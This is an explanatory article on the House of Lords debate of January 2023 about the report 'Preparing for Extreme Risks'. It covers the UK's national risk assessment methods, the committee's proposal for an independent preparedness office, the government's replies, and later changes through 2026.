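# The House of Lords debate of January 2023 on the report "Preparing for Extreme Risks"

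## What was the committee's report, and who debated it in January 2023?

On 12 January 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, spent two hours debating *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report on how well the country prepares for disasters. A select committee of twelve peers, chaired by the Conservative Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, had written the report. The committee concluded that the government assessed risks too secretly, over too short a period and with too little regard for unlikely disasters, and it recommended an independent office to check the government's preparations. By the time of the debate, ministers had accepted most of the recommendations in whole or in part but had rejected the new office.

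### The inquiry

Covid-19 prompted the inquiry. For a decade the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks, but it had expected influenza. Lord Arbuthnot recalled official advice that a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. He pointed out in the House of Lords' *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks* that the toll had passed 140,000 when the committee reported, and he put it at 211,000 when he opened the debate. Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2023), the official transcript of that day's business in the Lords, records that he credited the idea of a committee to Lord Rees of Ludlow, the Astronomer Royal and a long-standing writer on threats to civilisation. Lord Rees had proposed an inquiry into how the country assesses and plans for risks of every kind.

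The House appointed the committee in October 2020 and asked it to examine how the country assesses and plans for "disruptive national hazards". Official usage distinguishes hazards from threats, which involve malicious intent, but the committee covered both, including cyberattacks and engineered diseases as well as floods and solar storms. It used the Covid-19 pandemic as a case study but did not try to judge how it was handled. The committee asked whether the existing system was reliable, whether it could cope with events nobody had predicted or with damage across many areas of society at once, and how people outside government should take part.

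Lord Arbuthnot's colleagues on the committee were the former Defence Secretaries Lord Browne of Ladyton and Lord Robertson of Port Ellen, the civil engineer Lord Mair, Lord Rees, Lord Clement-Jones, Viscount Thurso, Baroness McGregor-Smith, Baroness Symons of Vernham Dean, and Lords O'Shaughnessy, Triesman and Willetts. Several already worked on extreme risks, and Lord Rees, Lord Browne and Lord Triesman declared links with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that also gave evidence to the inquiry. Appointing such members is a normal way to give a committee expertise, but some of them probably arrived believing that governments neglect extreme risks.

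The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions between November 2020 and June 2021, almost all of them online. It first heard from former government chief scientific advisers and the officials who run the national risk system. It then examined particular fields, including artificial intelligence, biosecurity, infrastructure and nuclear power, before hearing from insurers, soldiers, charities, local emergency planners and the devolved governments. Three novelists, Robert Harris, Adrian Tchaikovsky and Peter F Hamilton, also gave evidence. Witnesses in the last sessions included the responsible minister, Penny Mordaunt, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance.

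Members also read the restricted "Official-Sensitive" version of the government's risk assessment. They used it to test their conclusions but left its contents out of their report, and they advised ministers on it in two private conversations. Outside readers therefore cannot check this part of their work, although most of the criticisms also rest on evidence the committee published.

### The national risk system

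That assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), covers the most serious threats and hazards facing the United Kingdom and its overseas interests. At the time of the inquiry, the government renewed it every two years, and the 2019 edition contained about 130 risks. The National Risk Register is the version for the public, businesses and charities, and includes advice on how to prepare.

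A lead government department is the ministry responsible for a given risk, such as the environment department for environmental risks. Its Secretary of State must ensure that plans exist to prevent, reduce or respond to that risk. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, oversaw the NSRA and helped departments to prepare. Its director, Roger Hargreaves, compared its role to a referee's, and it had no power to formally audit departments' plans.

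For the NSRA, officials in each department identified dangers in their own field and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. They used their judgement to choose a scenario between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. The Secretariat asked independent expert groups to challenge the scenarios. Departments then completed a standard assessment of each risk, and the chief scientific advisers and ministerial committees reviewed and approved the NSRA.

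Local resilience forums bring together the emergency services, councils, health bodies and others in an area. They receive the Official-Sensitive NSRA and use it to write their own risk assessments and plans.

### Extreme risk and the committee's thesis

There is no single agreed definition of extreme risk, so the committee wrote its own. It defined an extreme risk as a high-impact event that would cause widespread damage to many aspects of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. Such an event may be global, national or regional, and could cause heavy loss of life, loss of value or serious harm to society.

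This definition does not depend on likelihood, so an extreme risk can be fairly probable, as a pandemic was, or very remote. The committee also meant to include chronic risks, which build up slowly, and gave antibiotic resistance and the collapse of ice sheets as examples. The word "event" fits those less well, since a slow change may have no single moment when an emergency begins.

The committee's central argument starts from the fact that modern systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to others. This means no two emergencies unfold alike, and a plan written for one forecast disaster may not suit the one that happens. But different disasters do some of the same damage. A solar storm and a cyberattack can both cut off electricity, and with it water and telephones. The committee therefore wanted the government to prepare for these shared effects and to put general resilience,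 the capacity to withstand shocks and recover from them, ahead of forecasting separate disasters. Since no ministry can supply that capacity alone, the committee called for a "whole of society" approach involving businesses, volunteers and the public.

Two speakers drew on experience to support the thesis. Lord Thurso counted three extreme events in the first 22 years of the century: the financial crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. He expected three more in the next 20 years, and thought they would be ones nobody had predicted. Baroness Brinton, a former county councillor in Cambridgeshire, recalled that local planners who had worked together through floods and chemical leaks responded quickly when foot-and-mouth disease broke out among livestock. These examples hardly test the thesis, but Brinton's shows how practice with one kind of emergency can help in another.

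The committee accepted that general preparation has limits, and would have kept a shorter list of very high-consequence risks and of risks that need specialised plans. Its members differed in emphasis. Lord Rees argued for better forecasting, telling the House that limited resources called for "a more rigorous assessment of what scenarios are most probable". Although a policy of preparing for anything does not settle how to divide a budget, the two positions are compatible, since a government can build general capacity and still need forecasts to decide which specialised measures to buy.

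### From report to debate

The committee published its report on 3 December 2021. By convention, the government replies in writing to a Lords committee within two months, so its reply was due in early February 2022, but it came in March. Lord Mair had cited the reply in a speech by 18 March, according to *Government responds select committee report considering risk assessment and risk planning*, an article from CSIC, the Cambridge infrastructure research centre where he was the founding head.

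In the week before Christmas 2022 the government published its Resilience Framework, a policy paper on preparing for emergencies with aims up to 2030. Ministers had promised a national resilience strategy in March 2021, and both Lord Browne and Baroness Twycross asked in the debate when it would appear. The framework was that strategy, and "national resilience strategy" had been its working title.

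Peers debated the report thirteen months after publication, with two government documents to consider alongside it. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister who replied, said she was sorry that more than a year had gone by. The debate was the last main business that Thursday. The House of Lords' *What's on in the Lords 9-12 January* lists three committee reports for the day. Peers had spent almost four hours jointly debating the other two, both about ministers' use of delegated powers to make law, before Lord Arbuthnot rose to speak at 4:08 pm.

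His motion was that the House "takes note" of the report. A motion in this form allows peers to discuss a document, and obliges a minister to answer them, without the House giving an opinion on it. Agreeing to the motion does not bind the government to carry out the recommendations. Peers customarily let such motions pass without a vote, as they did here, so the outcome does not show how much support the report had. Such a debate can put ministerial statements on the record, which mattered more than usual because the committee had been set up for a single inquiry and had ceased to exist once it reported.

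### The speakers

Fifteen peers spoke. The table lists them in speaking order, with the interests that committee members declared for the inquiry and those that speakers mentioned in the chamber. Crossbenchers are peers who belong to no party group.

| Speaker | Group | Part in the inquiry | Relevant interests or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom | Conservative | Chair | Chairs a resilience advisory company and an advisory panel of the defence firm Thales |
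| Lord Browne of Ladyton | Labour | Member | Vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Viscount Thurso | Liberal Democrat | Member | None declared |
| Lord Rees of Ludlow | Crossbench | Member | Research on existential risk at Cambridge; National Preparedness Commission |
| Bishop of Leicester | Bishops | None | None declared |
| Lord Harris of Haringey | Labour | Witness | Chairs the National Preparedness Commission |
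| Lord Robertson of Port Ellen | Labour | Member | Special adviser to BP |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | Member | Advisory board of Airmic, an association of risk managers |
| Lord Hunt of Wirral | Conservative | None | Insurance and legal interests |
| Baroness Twycross | Labour | Witness | London's Deputy Mayor for Fire and Resilience; National Preparedness Commission |
| Lord Mair | Crossbench | Member | Engineering consultant |
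| Lord Berkeley | Labour | None | Lives close to sea level in the Isles of Scilly |
| Baroness Brinton | Liberal Democrat, for the party | None | Vice-president of the Local Government Association |
| Baroness Chapman of Darlington | Labour, for the party | None | None declared |
| Baroness Neville-Rolfe | Conservative, for the government | None | Minister of State, Cabinet Office |

Seven of the fifteen speakers had sat on the committee, and two others had given evidence to it. Three more spoke for their parties or the government. The Bishop of Leicester, Lord Hunt and Lord Berkeley were the only backbenchers who had taken no part in the inquiry. Lord Harris disclosed that Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Rees belonged to his National Preparedness Commission, an independent body that promotes readiness for major crises, and that he and eight colleagues from the commission had given evidence to the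 inquiry. These ties may partly explain the report's warm reception in the chamber.

The three backbenchers each raised something new. Lord Hunt, a former chairman of the British Insurance Brokers' Association, wanted the government to draw on insurers' experience of rare and costly events. Lord Berkeley warned that a long list of accepted recommendations might conceal how little was done. The Bishop made the only complaint about the report itself, which was that it ignored faith groups despite their work during Covid-19. Lord Arbuthnot conceded the point, although the committee had heard from the Salvation Army's head of emergency response.

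Baroness Brinton, who had been the Liberal Democrats' health spokesperson during the pandemic, listed seven exercises and reports on infectious disease from 2015 to 2018. One of the exercises, in 2016, concerned MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. She complained that officials had done this work and then failed to use it. Baroness Chapman welcomed the government's direction and asked practical questions about dates and progress.

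Baroness Neville-Rolfe called the report "eye-opening" and answered some of the points raised. She said the government had appointed a head of resilience. Baroness Chapman and Lord Harris had not known this, and both interrupted to check that they had heard correctly. She expected a new National Risk Register "in the coming months". She gave no opening date for a promised training academy and did not respond to the proposal for a reserve of current and former civil servants for emergencies. When Lord Clement-Jones pressed her on how far ahead the National Security Risk Assessment would look, and Lord Berkeley on independent monitoring, she offered to consider their points further.

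No speaker disputed that the country had been badly prepared or that general resilience was the right aim. Lord Arbuthnot was criticising a government of his own party, and Lord Robertson, a minister in the Labour government of the 1990s, said that some of the weaknesses predated the Conservatives' twelve years in office. The main disagreement was between the minister, who thought existing committees and a new annual statement to Parliament would hold departments to account, and peers from all sides who wanted an outside check. Committee members also differed on whether the framework provided for this. Lord Robertson thought it had addressed the lack of external challenge, at least on paper, while Lord Arbuthnot found it "shy" of external challenge and saw a continuing risk of complacency.

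## Why did the committee say the national risk assessment was unreliable?

The committee thought the scores in the National Security Risk Assessment seemed more exact than the evidence behind them. It also thought officials did not look far enough ahead and studied each danger too much in isolation. The government has addressed part of this criticism. Since 2023 it has scored accidents and natural hazards over five years and published far more of its findings. It still scores deliberate attacks over two years, and its published matrix has no separate measure of how vulnerable the country is.

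### How the scores worked

Departments first chose a reasonable worst-case scenario, then scored the impact and likelihood of that scenario rather than of the risk in general. A department that chose a more severe flood would normally give it a higher impact score and a lower likelihood score. The scores therefore depended heavily on the choice of scenario, which the committee called subjective.

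Officials scored each scenario's likelihood from 1 to 5, using qualitative evidence and, where available, historical data and numerical models. According to the House of Lords report, each extra point meant a tenfold increase in likelihood, so a scenario scoring 4 was about a thousand times as likely as one scoring 1. Officials also scored impact from 1 to 5, again with tenfold steps. Impact covered harm to human welfare, the economy, essential services, the environment, public behaviour, security and international relations. Officials then plotted likelihood over the next two years against impact on a matrix, which was a main tool for setting priorities.

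The two-year limit also helped determine which risks the assessment included. NSRA guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) limits the assessment to scenarios with "a credible possibility" of occurring in the next two years. In the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Roger Hargreaves of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat confirmed that the NSRA left out anything below a minimum likelihood. He said a large meteor strike was a borderline case, which officials had excluded because they could not usefully assess or plan for it. He thought academics were better placed to consider some such risks.

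### The two-year horizon

Hargreaves defended the short horizon as an aid to planning. He said that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look, and that two years or less is enough to improve the response to most emergencies considerably. He thought two years was a fair balance because short forecasts suit malicious threats, while longer ones matter more for other risks. Departments also received information about longer trends.

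Lord Rees replied that a risk can justify long-term investment even if it stays the same from year to year. Some protective equipment keeps for 10 or 20 years, so it is worth stocking even if the annual chance of a pandemic is below 5%. Hargreaves answered that organisations were free to plan beyond the NSRA's timeframe, and already did so for floods. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, agreed with the critics, saying, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

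The estimated chance of a severe solar storm depends on how many years the assessment covers. Such a storm could send currents through the power grid and damage transformers that take weeks or months to repair. The country would probably have about 12 hours' warning, but would not know how severe the storm would be until 15 to 30 minutes before it struck. If the chance of a storm in any year is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The results below are illustrative and do not come from the committee or the government.

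| Average frequency of the storm | Chance within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Once in 200 years | 1% | 2.5% | 7% |

A storm that comes once a century on average is unlikely within two years but has a one-in-seven chance of occurring within 15. However, a longer period raises the likelihood of all unlikely risks that stay constant from year to year by roughly the same proportion, so it barely changes their ranking. The longer period matters more for risks that are growing, such as the engineered pandemics and cyberattacks that worried Lord Rees, and for those that would otherwise fall below the minimum likelihood.

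Lord Arbuthnot used the same example in the debate, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. He said the government had once treated a storm like the Carrington Event of 1859, the largest on record, as a one-in-100-year risk, but had changed this to one in 200 about ten years before the debate because no such storm had come for more than a century. He called this "an odd approach to probability".

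He gave no source for this history. If it is right, the reasoning was less odd than he suggested. If storms come once a century on average, the chance of none in the 163 years from 1859 to the debate is about 19%. If they come once every 200 years, it is about 44%. The long gap is some evidence for the lower rate, though a single gap is not enough to establish it. Halving the likelihood would also have lowered the storm's likelihood score by only about a third of a point, on a scale where each point is a tenfold change.

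The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) appears to place severe space weather in the band for a 5–25% chance within five years, which is equivalent to between about once a century and once in 18 years. This is higher than the earlier rating of one in 200 years, which would fall in the band below. However, the 2026 score may be based on a milder storm than the Carrington Event, so the two ratings may not be for the same kind of storm.

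The committee also objected that some risks change quickly between editions. A research programme at the Alan Turing Institute called this the "velocity" of a risk and wanted officials to assess it too. Other witnesses wanted a "live" assessment that officials updated continually. Professor Gideon Henderson, the environment department's chief scientific adviser, agreed but wanted to keep a regular deadline, because deadlines force people to act.

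### Uncertain likelihoods and averaged harm

The committee found that likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for attacks, where officials had few statistics to work from. Each point on the scale represented a tenfold difference, so this uncertainty amounted to at least one point, and a risk's position on the matrix could be largely guesswork. The committee concluded that the matrix might create false confidence. Vallance warned decision-makers not to judge how much attention a risk deserved by its position alone.

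Hargreaves thought the scores brought some discipline to planning. Before 2005, he said, people at planning meetings would "empty their brains of every conceivable horrible situation" and then plan according to their prejudices. This is a fair argument for estimating likelihood, but it does not show that the estimates were precise enough to rank 130 risks.

Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, criticised the impact score, which officials calculated by averaging the scores for seven kinds of harm. He did not think the average meant anything. It would hide a catastrophe that was severe in only one respect. A disaster that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for each of the other six would average 1.6, the same as an event that scored 2 on four counts and 1 on three.

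The best-known mistake also concerned impact. The 2017 National Risk Register gave both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases, which included new coronaviruses, 4 out of 5 for likelihood over the next five years. But officials thought influenza might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while they expected an emerging disease to cause symptoms in several thousand and kill up to 100. Lord Arbuthnot gave the House a Covid-19 death toll about 2,000 times that estimate of 100. Looking more than five years ahead would not have corrected the estimate, because officials had already judged such a disease likely. Several scenarios for the same disease might have helped, and three current or former Government Chief Scientific Advisers suggested using more than one scenario for a risk.

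Hargreaves said officials had expected such outbreaks to die out quickly, as others had in the previous 20 years. Covid-19 fell between the two categories, partly because people without symptoms could spread it. He said everyone had agreed that influenza was the pandemic to plan for, and that officials had not ignored any significant minority warning about coronaviruses. Dr Piers Millett, another witness, remembered senior policymakers reacting with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions. A reluctance to consider worse cases may therefore have contributed to the consensus.

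Officials could also miss a risk altogether. Icelandic volcanoes erupt often, but the 2008 and 2010 registers did not mention them. When Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, 12 European countries closed 300 airports because of the ash, which cost airlines $1.7 billion.

### Failures that spread

The NSRA mostly scored each risk separately, although one failure often causes others. Lord Mair gave the example of Storm Desmond, which flooded Lancaster in 2015 and cut off electricity to 61,000 properties. Supply took six days to return to normal. Telephone and internet connections failed with the power, and people who could not reach the 111 medical helpline, their doctors or pharmacies went to the hospital's emergency department. The hospital had generators and 14 days' fuel, but other care facilities such as nursing homes had no back-up. Schools closed and struggled to contact parents, few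 cash machines worked, and the more modern buildings had trouble with water and sewerage.

A score based on the number of properties under water would have missed much of the harm from this flood. Professor Jim Hall of Oxford University told the committee that his team had modelled failures in the electricity system and found that 40% of them led to failures in other infrastructure. In separate work, the team found that 15% of the country's homes were at risk of flooding, while 60% depended on infrastructure that was itself at risk.

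Officials combined the common consequences of the risks in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) into "national resilience planning assumptions", which set out how large each kind of disruption might be and how long it might last. The committee accepted that these were useful but wanted the NSRA itself to focus on common consequences too. Ian Lisk, chair of the Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies that reviews parts of the NSRA, cautioned that no country had yet found a neat way to assess linked risks.

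Lord Arbuthnot also complained that the matrix left out vulnerability, meaning how badly prepared the country is for a given event. The committee wanted a second matrix that plotted impact against vulnerability. Such a matrix can show weaknesses that deserve attention even when nobody can say how likely the disaster is. But it cannot by itself determine how much to spend, because a government with limited money must still decide which disasters are likely enough to prepare for.

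### The dispute over secrecy

Outside experts could have corrected some of these faults, but the committee found that secrecy excluded many of them. The government classified the NSRA at two levels, Official-Sensitive and Secret. Nine expert groups examined risks that crossed departmental boundaries, but details of their membership were not readily available. Even the Natural Hazards Partnership could not review the whole process, because some of its member agencies lacked the necessary security clearance.

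Hargreaves accepted part of the criticism. He said that finding a way to include independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round", but that officials could not invite comments from everyone with a passing interest. Dr David Blagden, a security scholar at Exeter University, argued that there were good reasons to keep some information about attacks secret, but that these did not apply to floods or storms. The committee similarly concluded that much of the Official-Sensitive version should be published.

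Baroness Twycross, who chaired London's resilience forum, told the House that the government often asked local forums to plan for a risk without giving them its planning assumptions. When it did share them, it did not explain their basis. Forums have a duty to warn and inform the public and their partners, but the government has no equivalent duty, and she wanted the law to require departments to share information. The minister did not respond to that proposal. If planners elsewhere had the same experience, the people who most needed the government's work on shared effects often could not use it.

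### What the committee wanted, and what changed

The government was already reviewing its method when the committee reported. It had commissioned what it called a "semi-independent" review from the Royal Academy of Engineering, which Baroness Neville-Rolfe dated to September 2021, three months before the committee published. The academy and the committee both recommended more attention to vulnerability. The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) described the government's own exercise as the most substantial review of the NSRA since it began. It is therefore hard to say which changes the committee brought about.

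The table shows the committee's main requests alongside that response and the position in later registers. It includes a scheme by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn, who groups dangers by how governments need to manage them. One class covers severe but improbable accidents, and another covers well-understood dangers whose damage is delayed.

| What the committee wanted | March 2022 response | Later registers |
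|---|---|---|
| A five-year horizon, with yearly reassessment | Up to five years where appropriate, but two for malicious risks; continuous updating | Five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones |
| A 15-year assessment of chronic, unpredictable, unlikely and very serious risks | A separate method for chronic risks, but no 15-year assessment | A separate analysis of chronic risks; likelihood scores stop at five years |
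| An impact-vulnerability matrix | A promise to consider a greater focus on vulnerability | The 2026 matrix shows only impact and likelihood |
| Several scenarios for some risks | Yes, where impacts and responses would differ | Eight linked scenarios in 2026 |
| Cascading scenarios drawn from infrastructure models | Exercises on how risks interact | The 2026 guide describes a power cut spreading to water, communications and transport |
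| Renn's categories | "Due consideration" | Two types in 2026, acute and chronic |
| A focus on common consequences, with a short list of the gravest risks | The planning assumptions already did this | The 2026 guide stresses common consequences and picks out the most significant of 95 risks |
| A presumption of publication | Agreement in principle to share as much as possible | "Transparent by default" since 2023, with some omissions |
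| An interactive web portal | An intention to give the next register a digital basis | The 2023 edition also appeared as web pages |

Lord Rees wanted planning to look perhaps 20 years ahead. When Lord Clement-Jones pressed Baroness Neville-Rolfe on the time horizon, she agreed that "the main focus is on the next five years" and did not commit to looking further ahead.

Later governments kept to that position. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reported that the 2023 register scored non-malicious risks over five years and malicious ones over two. A new edition followed in January 2025. That October, the security minister Dan Jarvis wrote that the register dealt with events likely in the next two to five years, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025). The guide to the latest edition, the UK Government's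 *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, describes the same two horizons. The five-year period was a return to the practice of 2017, at least for published likelihoods of disease.

Assessing attacks over two years and other risks over five creates a new difficulty, because their likelihood scores are no longer directly comparable. Hargreaves had told the committee that the great merit of a single assessment was that planners could compare attacks and accidents on the same basis. If an attack and an accident each have a 2% chance of happening in any year, the attack has about a 4% chance over two years and scores 3 on the 2026 scale, while the accident has about a 10% chance over five years and scores 4. The accident scores higher only because officials assess it over a longer period. The government says it treats attacks differently because malicious threats change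 faster and forecasts of them become too uncertain after two years. A commentator in Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* welcomed the longer period for other risks but thought two years too short for attacks.

According to the UK Government's 2026 guide, officials also now base the impact score on the most severe kinds of harm, which answers Beddington's objection to averaging. The guide's likelihood bands differ by a factor of about five, rather than the tenfold steps the committee described, but narrower bands do not make the estimates more certain. The main pandemic entry now assumes an unknown pathogen, so planning for the next pandemic no longer depends on officials guessing the virus correctly. The entry assumes symptoms in up to half the population and has the highest impact score.

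The government went furthest on publication. The Cabinet Office (2023) described the 2023 register as the first to match the classified NSRA in structure, content and method, and said it had left out sensitive information in only a few cases. The number of published risks rose from 38 in 2020 to 89 in 2023 and 95 in 2026. The committee had also wanted a shorter document, which is hard to combine with publishing more. Readers can now see most of the government's reasoning, but they cannot check that the omissions are few, because the Official-Sensitive version remains unpublished.

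## Who should check that the government is prepared, and who should pay?

The committee wanted an independent office to audit ministries' plans for disasters, and wanted the Treasury to stop discouraging spending on prevention. The government agreed with both aims but did not create the office or set the spending target the committee requested. Instead, it strengthened the Cabinet Office and left each ministry responsible for its own risks. In July 2026 peers were still calling for an independent body.

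### Plans that nobody audited

The health department led on pandemics, so other ministries could treat a pandemic as another department's responsibility. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, told the committee that the Department for Education had no specific policy for responding to a pandemic. According to the House of Lords report, the Ministry of Defence had noticed in an exercise on the combined effects of Covid-19 and Brexit that departments were potentially planning alone, without understanding how much they might need one another's help.

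The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could urge departments to work together and settle their disagreements, but it could not compel them. Hargreaves called this approach "carrot rather than stick". Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, doubted that the Secretariat had the authority to do more.

Pickles said Parliament's last report on the risk of a pandemic was more than ten years old and had come from a Lords committee. The peers accepted the criticism and wrote that Parliament had been "too passive".

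### The proposed office

The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the ministries, under a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards of preparation, audit each department against them and look for failures to invest. Ministers would sign off its annual reports and lay them before Parliament for debate. The office could also commission research and would keep a digital library of lessons from past exercises and emergencies. A permanent council of experts would challenge its work. The committee also wanted a joint committee of both Houses with access to the classified risk assessment.

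Some witnesses would have preferred a minister for resilience. Sir Oliver Letwin, who had held that responsibility in government, thought no such minister would ever be senior enough to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister pay for something that was not yet happening. The committee agreed. However, the office it proposed might have met the same resistance, because the committee did not suggest giving it the power to order departments to act or money to distribute. The office's influence would have depended on publicity and on Parliament's willingness to use its findings.

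### Why ministers refused

In March 2022 the government promised to consider the office and the chief risk officer further once it had the results of the Covid-19 Inquiry and an internal review of crisis management. The UK Government response also warned that any change should "avoid unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". This worry is reasonable, since a department whose plan had passed an outside audit could blame the auditor if the plan failed.

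In January 2023 Baroness Neville-Rolfe told the House that the government had decided not to establish a new body but was addressing "the spirit" of the recommendation. Ministers made that decision before the Covid-19 Inquiry had reported, without waiting for one of the two results they had cited.

Several peers answered the point about accountability by citing bodies that already monitor ministers without replacing them. Lord Rees wanted a statutory institute like the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent forecasts of the public finances, or the Climate Change Committee, which advises on climate targets and reports to Parliament on progress. Ministers are still accountable for both the budget and climate policy. Lord Browne asked whether the government had considered using the arrangements for climate policy as a model, and Lord Harris quoted Letwin's call for a national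 resilience Act based on the Climate Change Act.

The climate example also shows that an independent watchdog can make a failure hard to hide, but ministers can still leave it uncorrected. The Climate Change Committee reported in 2021 that the country's efforts to adapt were falling behind the growing risk. Five years later, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026), MPs cited the committee's latest advice as evidence that the country was still badly prepared.

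Neville-Rolfe proposed relying on Parliament instead, calling its existing committee system the most effective way to hold departments to account, according to the Parallel Parliament transcript. This was a weak answer to the report, which had found Parliament's scrutiny inadequate. Most Commons select committees follow a single department, and Pickles had warned that they were unlikely to break down the separation between ministries. They also have many other subjects to examine. An auditor's yearly findings would probably have helped them.

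### What the Resilience Framework offered

The government set out its own arrangements in the Resilience Framework of December 2022. It based them on a shared understanding of risk, prevention where possible, and the involvement of the whole of society. The main changes were these:

- A head of resilience would oversee departments' emergency planning, with a new resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office. A separate unit would handle crises as they happened.
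- A subcommittee of the National Security Council, the Cabinet committee for security policy, would give ministers a regular place to discuss resilience.
- Ministers would make an annual statement to Parliament on risks and the government's performance.
- A UK Resilience Academy, built out of the existing Emergency Planning College, would train people inside and outside government.

Lord Rees said the head of resilience would rank with the National Security Adviser, and thought the scheme's success would depend heavily on the persistence of the first person in the post. Lord Clement-Jones doubted that the new directorate would have "any teeth" against the lead departments. Lord Harris feared that the annual statement would become a formality, and wanted both Houses to debate it and a joint committee to follow up.

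The subcommittee replaced an earlier one on threats, hazards and contingencies, which ministers had abolished. The earlier one had stopped work in July 2019, a few months before the pandemic. Lord Browne asked why, and how the government would protect the new structures from another "consolidation". Neville-Rolfe did not explain the decision. Browne's question was a good one, because a prime minister can rearrange Cabinet committees and units at will, whereas abolishing a statutory body normally requires Parliament's consent.

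### What agreement "in principle" committed the government to

Several speakers were reassured that the government had rejected only two recommendations, but in its 30 replies it had accepted only nine outright. In 18 it agreed with "the principle", and in one it deferred a decision on renaming the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

The government rejected the committee's proposal that the companies and public bodies running critical national infrastructure be legally required to publish audited plans for keeping their services going in an emergency. It replied that departments already encouraged such plans and that publishing them could help an attacker. Lord Clement-Jones thought the lack of a legal duty might prove the "Achilles heel" of the whole system, and Baroness Chapman asked ministers to reconsider. The audits could have been kept confidential, so the security objection applies only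 to publication.

The government also rejected a proposal to pay volunteers for days of work they missed while helping in an emergency, but it left open most of the committee's other ideas about volunteering. Lord Arbuthnot did not consider either rejected proposal central to the report.

Lord Berkeley paraphrased the government's attitude as "we'll talk about it a bit more and not do a great deal". The table compares the label on some of the replies with what the government promised to do.

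| Recommendation | Label | Undertaking in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| An independent office and a chief risk officer | Agreed in principle | To consider both further |
| A resilience spending target and an infrastructure register | Agreed in principle | To explore investment in the coming strategy, with no mention of a target or register |
| A household brochure every two years | Agreed in principle | To consider ways of informing the public |
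| A legal duty to make emergency plans for land below reservoirs | Agreed in principle | To consider it alongside a safety review |
| A forum for business | Agreed in principle | To create a business group within the UK Resilience Forum |
| An annual parliamentary debate on the risk assessment | Agreed in principle | To hold the debate |
| A residential course for future leaders | Accepted | To consider it and publish a statement by June 2022 |
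| Up-to-date official guidance | Accepted | To review all of it by the end of 2022 |

Berkeley's criticism was right on independent scrutiny and money, the two subjects on which the committee asked ministers to give something up. On both, the government agreed in principle but committed itself to almost nothing. His criticism was less fair on some of the smaller proposals, such as the business group, where the government also agreed in principle but made a definite promise.

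The government's outright acceptance of a proposal did not guarantee results either. In June 2026 the Conservative spokesman Mike Wood complained that the main guidance on the role of local resilience forums in an emergency dated from 2013. If so, the review promised for 2022 had not led to an update, and Wood's own party had been in office for most of the time since 2013.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry and after

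In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry went further than the peers. It recommended abolishing the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of them. It also recommended a single ministerial committee for such emergencies, and an independent statutory body to advise on and assess preparations.

The government replied in January 2025 and published a Resilience Action Plan that July. In the June 2026 debate, the Cabinet Office minister James Frith said a single Cabinet committee now oversaw resilience. Each risk still had a lead department, but the government's crisis manual, the Amber Book, now gave the Cabinet Office an explicit leadership role in the most serious emergencies. Frith also described the National Situation Centre, which gathers data during crises, as an improvement in line with the inquiry's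 recommendations, although the centre had opened in 2021, three years before the inquiry made them.

Ministers had promised a fuller account of what the Cabinet Office and the lead departments should each do, to be published by spring 2026. Wood said in June that it had not appeared. He cited experts at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, who warned that dividing responsibility between the Cabinet Office, the energy department and the electricity system operator could slow the response to a national power cut.

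The government now has more ways of testing its plans. Frith mentioned a "red team" in the Government Office for Science, which challenges officials' assumptions, and reviews by panels of independent experts. These meet part of the committee's demand for challenge. But Frith did not say that the government would publish their findings, and publication is what would have made the proposed office useful to Parliament. The main public account of progress comes from the government itself, in its annual statements and a report on the action plan (UK Government, 2026).

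Lord Harris returned to the subject in a Lords debate in July 2026. Ministers had promised a defence readiness bill to prepare industry and essential services for war, but they left it out of the King's Speech, the government's list of planned legislation. Lord Harris wanted to use the delay to widen the bill to cover civil emergencies. It would place legal duties on departments, councils and large businesses, and create an independent body, "a bit like the Climate Change Committee", to judge their progress. A separate cyber security and resilience bill was about to have its main Lords debate, but Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, said it left unclear what a "whole of government" or "whole of society" approach to resilience meant. She complained that governments had altered the Cabinet Office's crisis arrangements and then changed them back.

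Parliament has meanwhile resumed its own scrutiny. The Lords appointed a National Resilience Committee on 27 January 2026, to report by 30 November, according to the Hazards Forum (2026), which submitted evidence. Its first witnesses, listed in the House of Lords' *National Resilience Committee*, included the head of training at the Resilience Academy, so the promised academy, at least, had been set up. In July the committee questioned the security minister and Hargreaves. An uncorrected transcript, the House of Lords' *National Resilience Committee* (2026), still gives Hargreaves's title as director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the name that the earlier committee had wanted to change.

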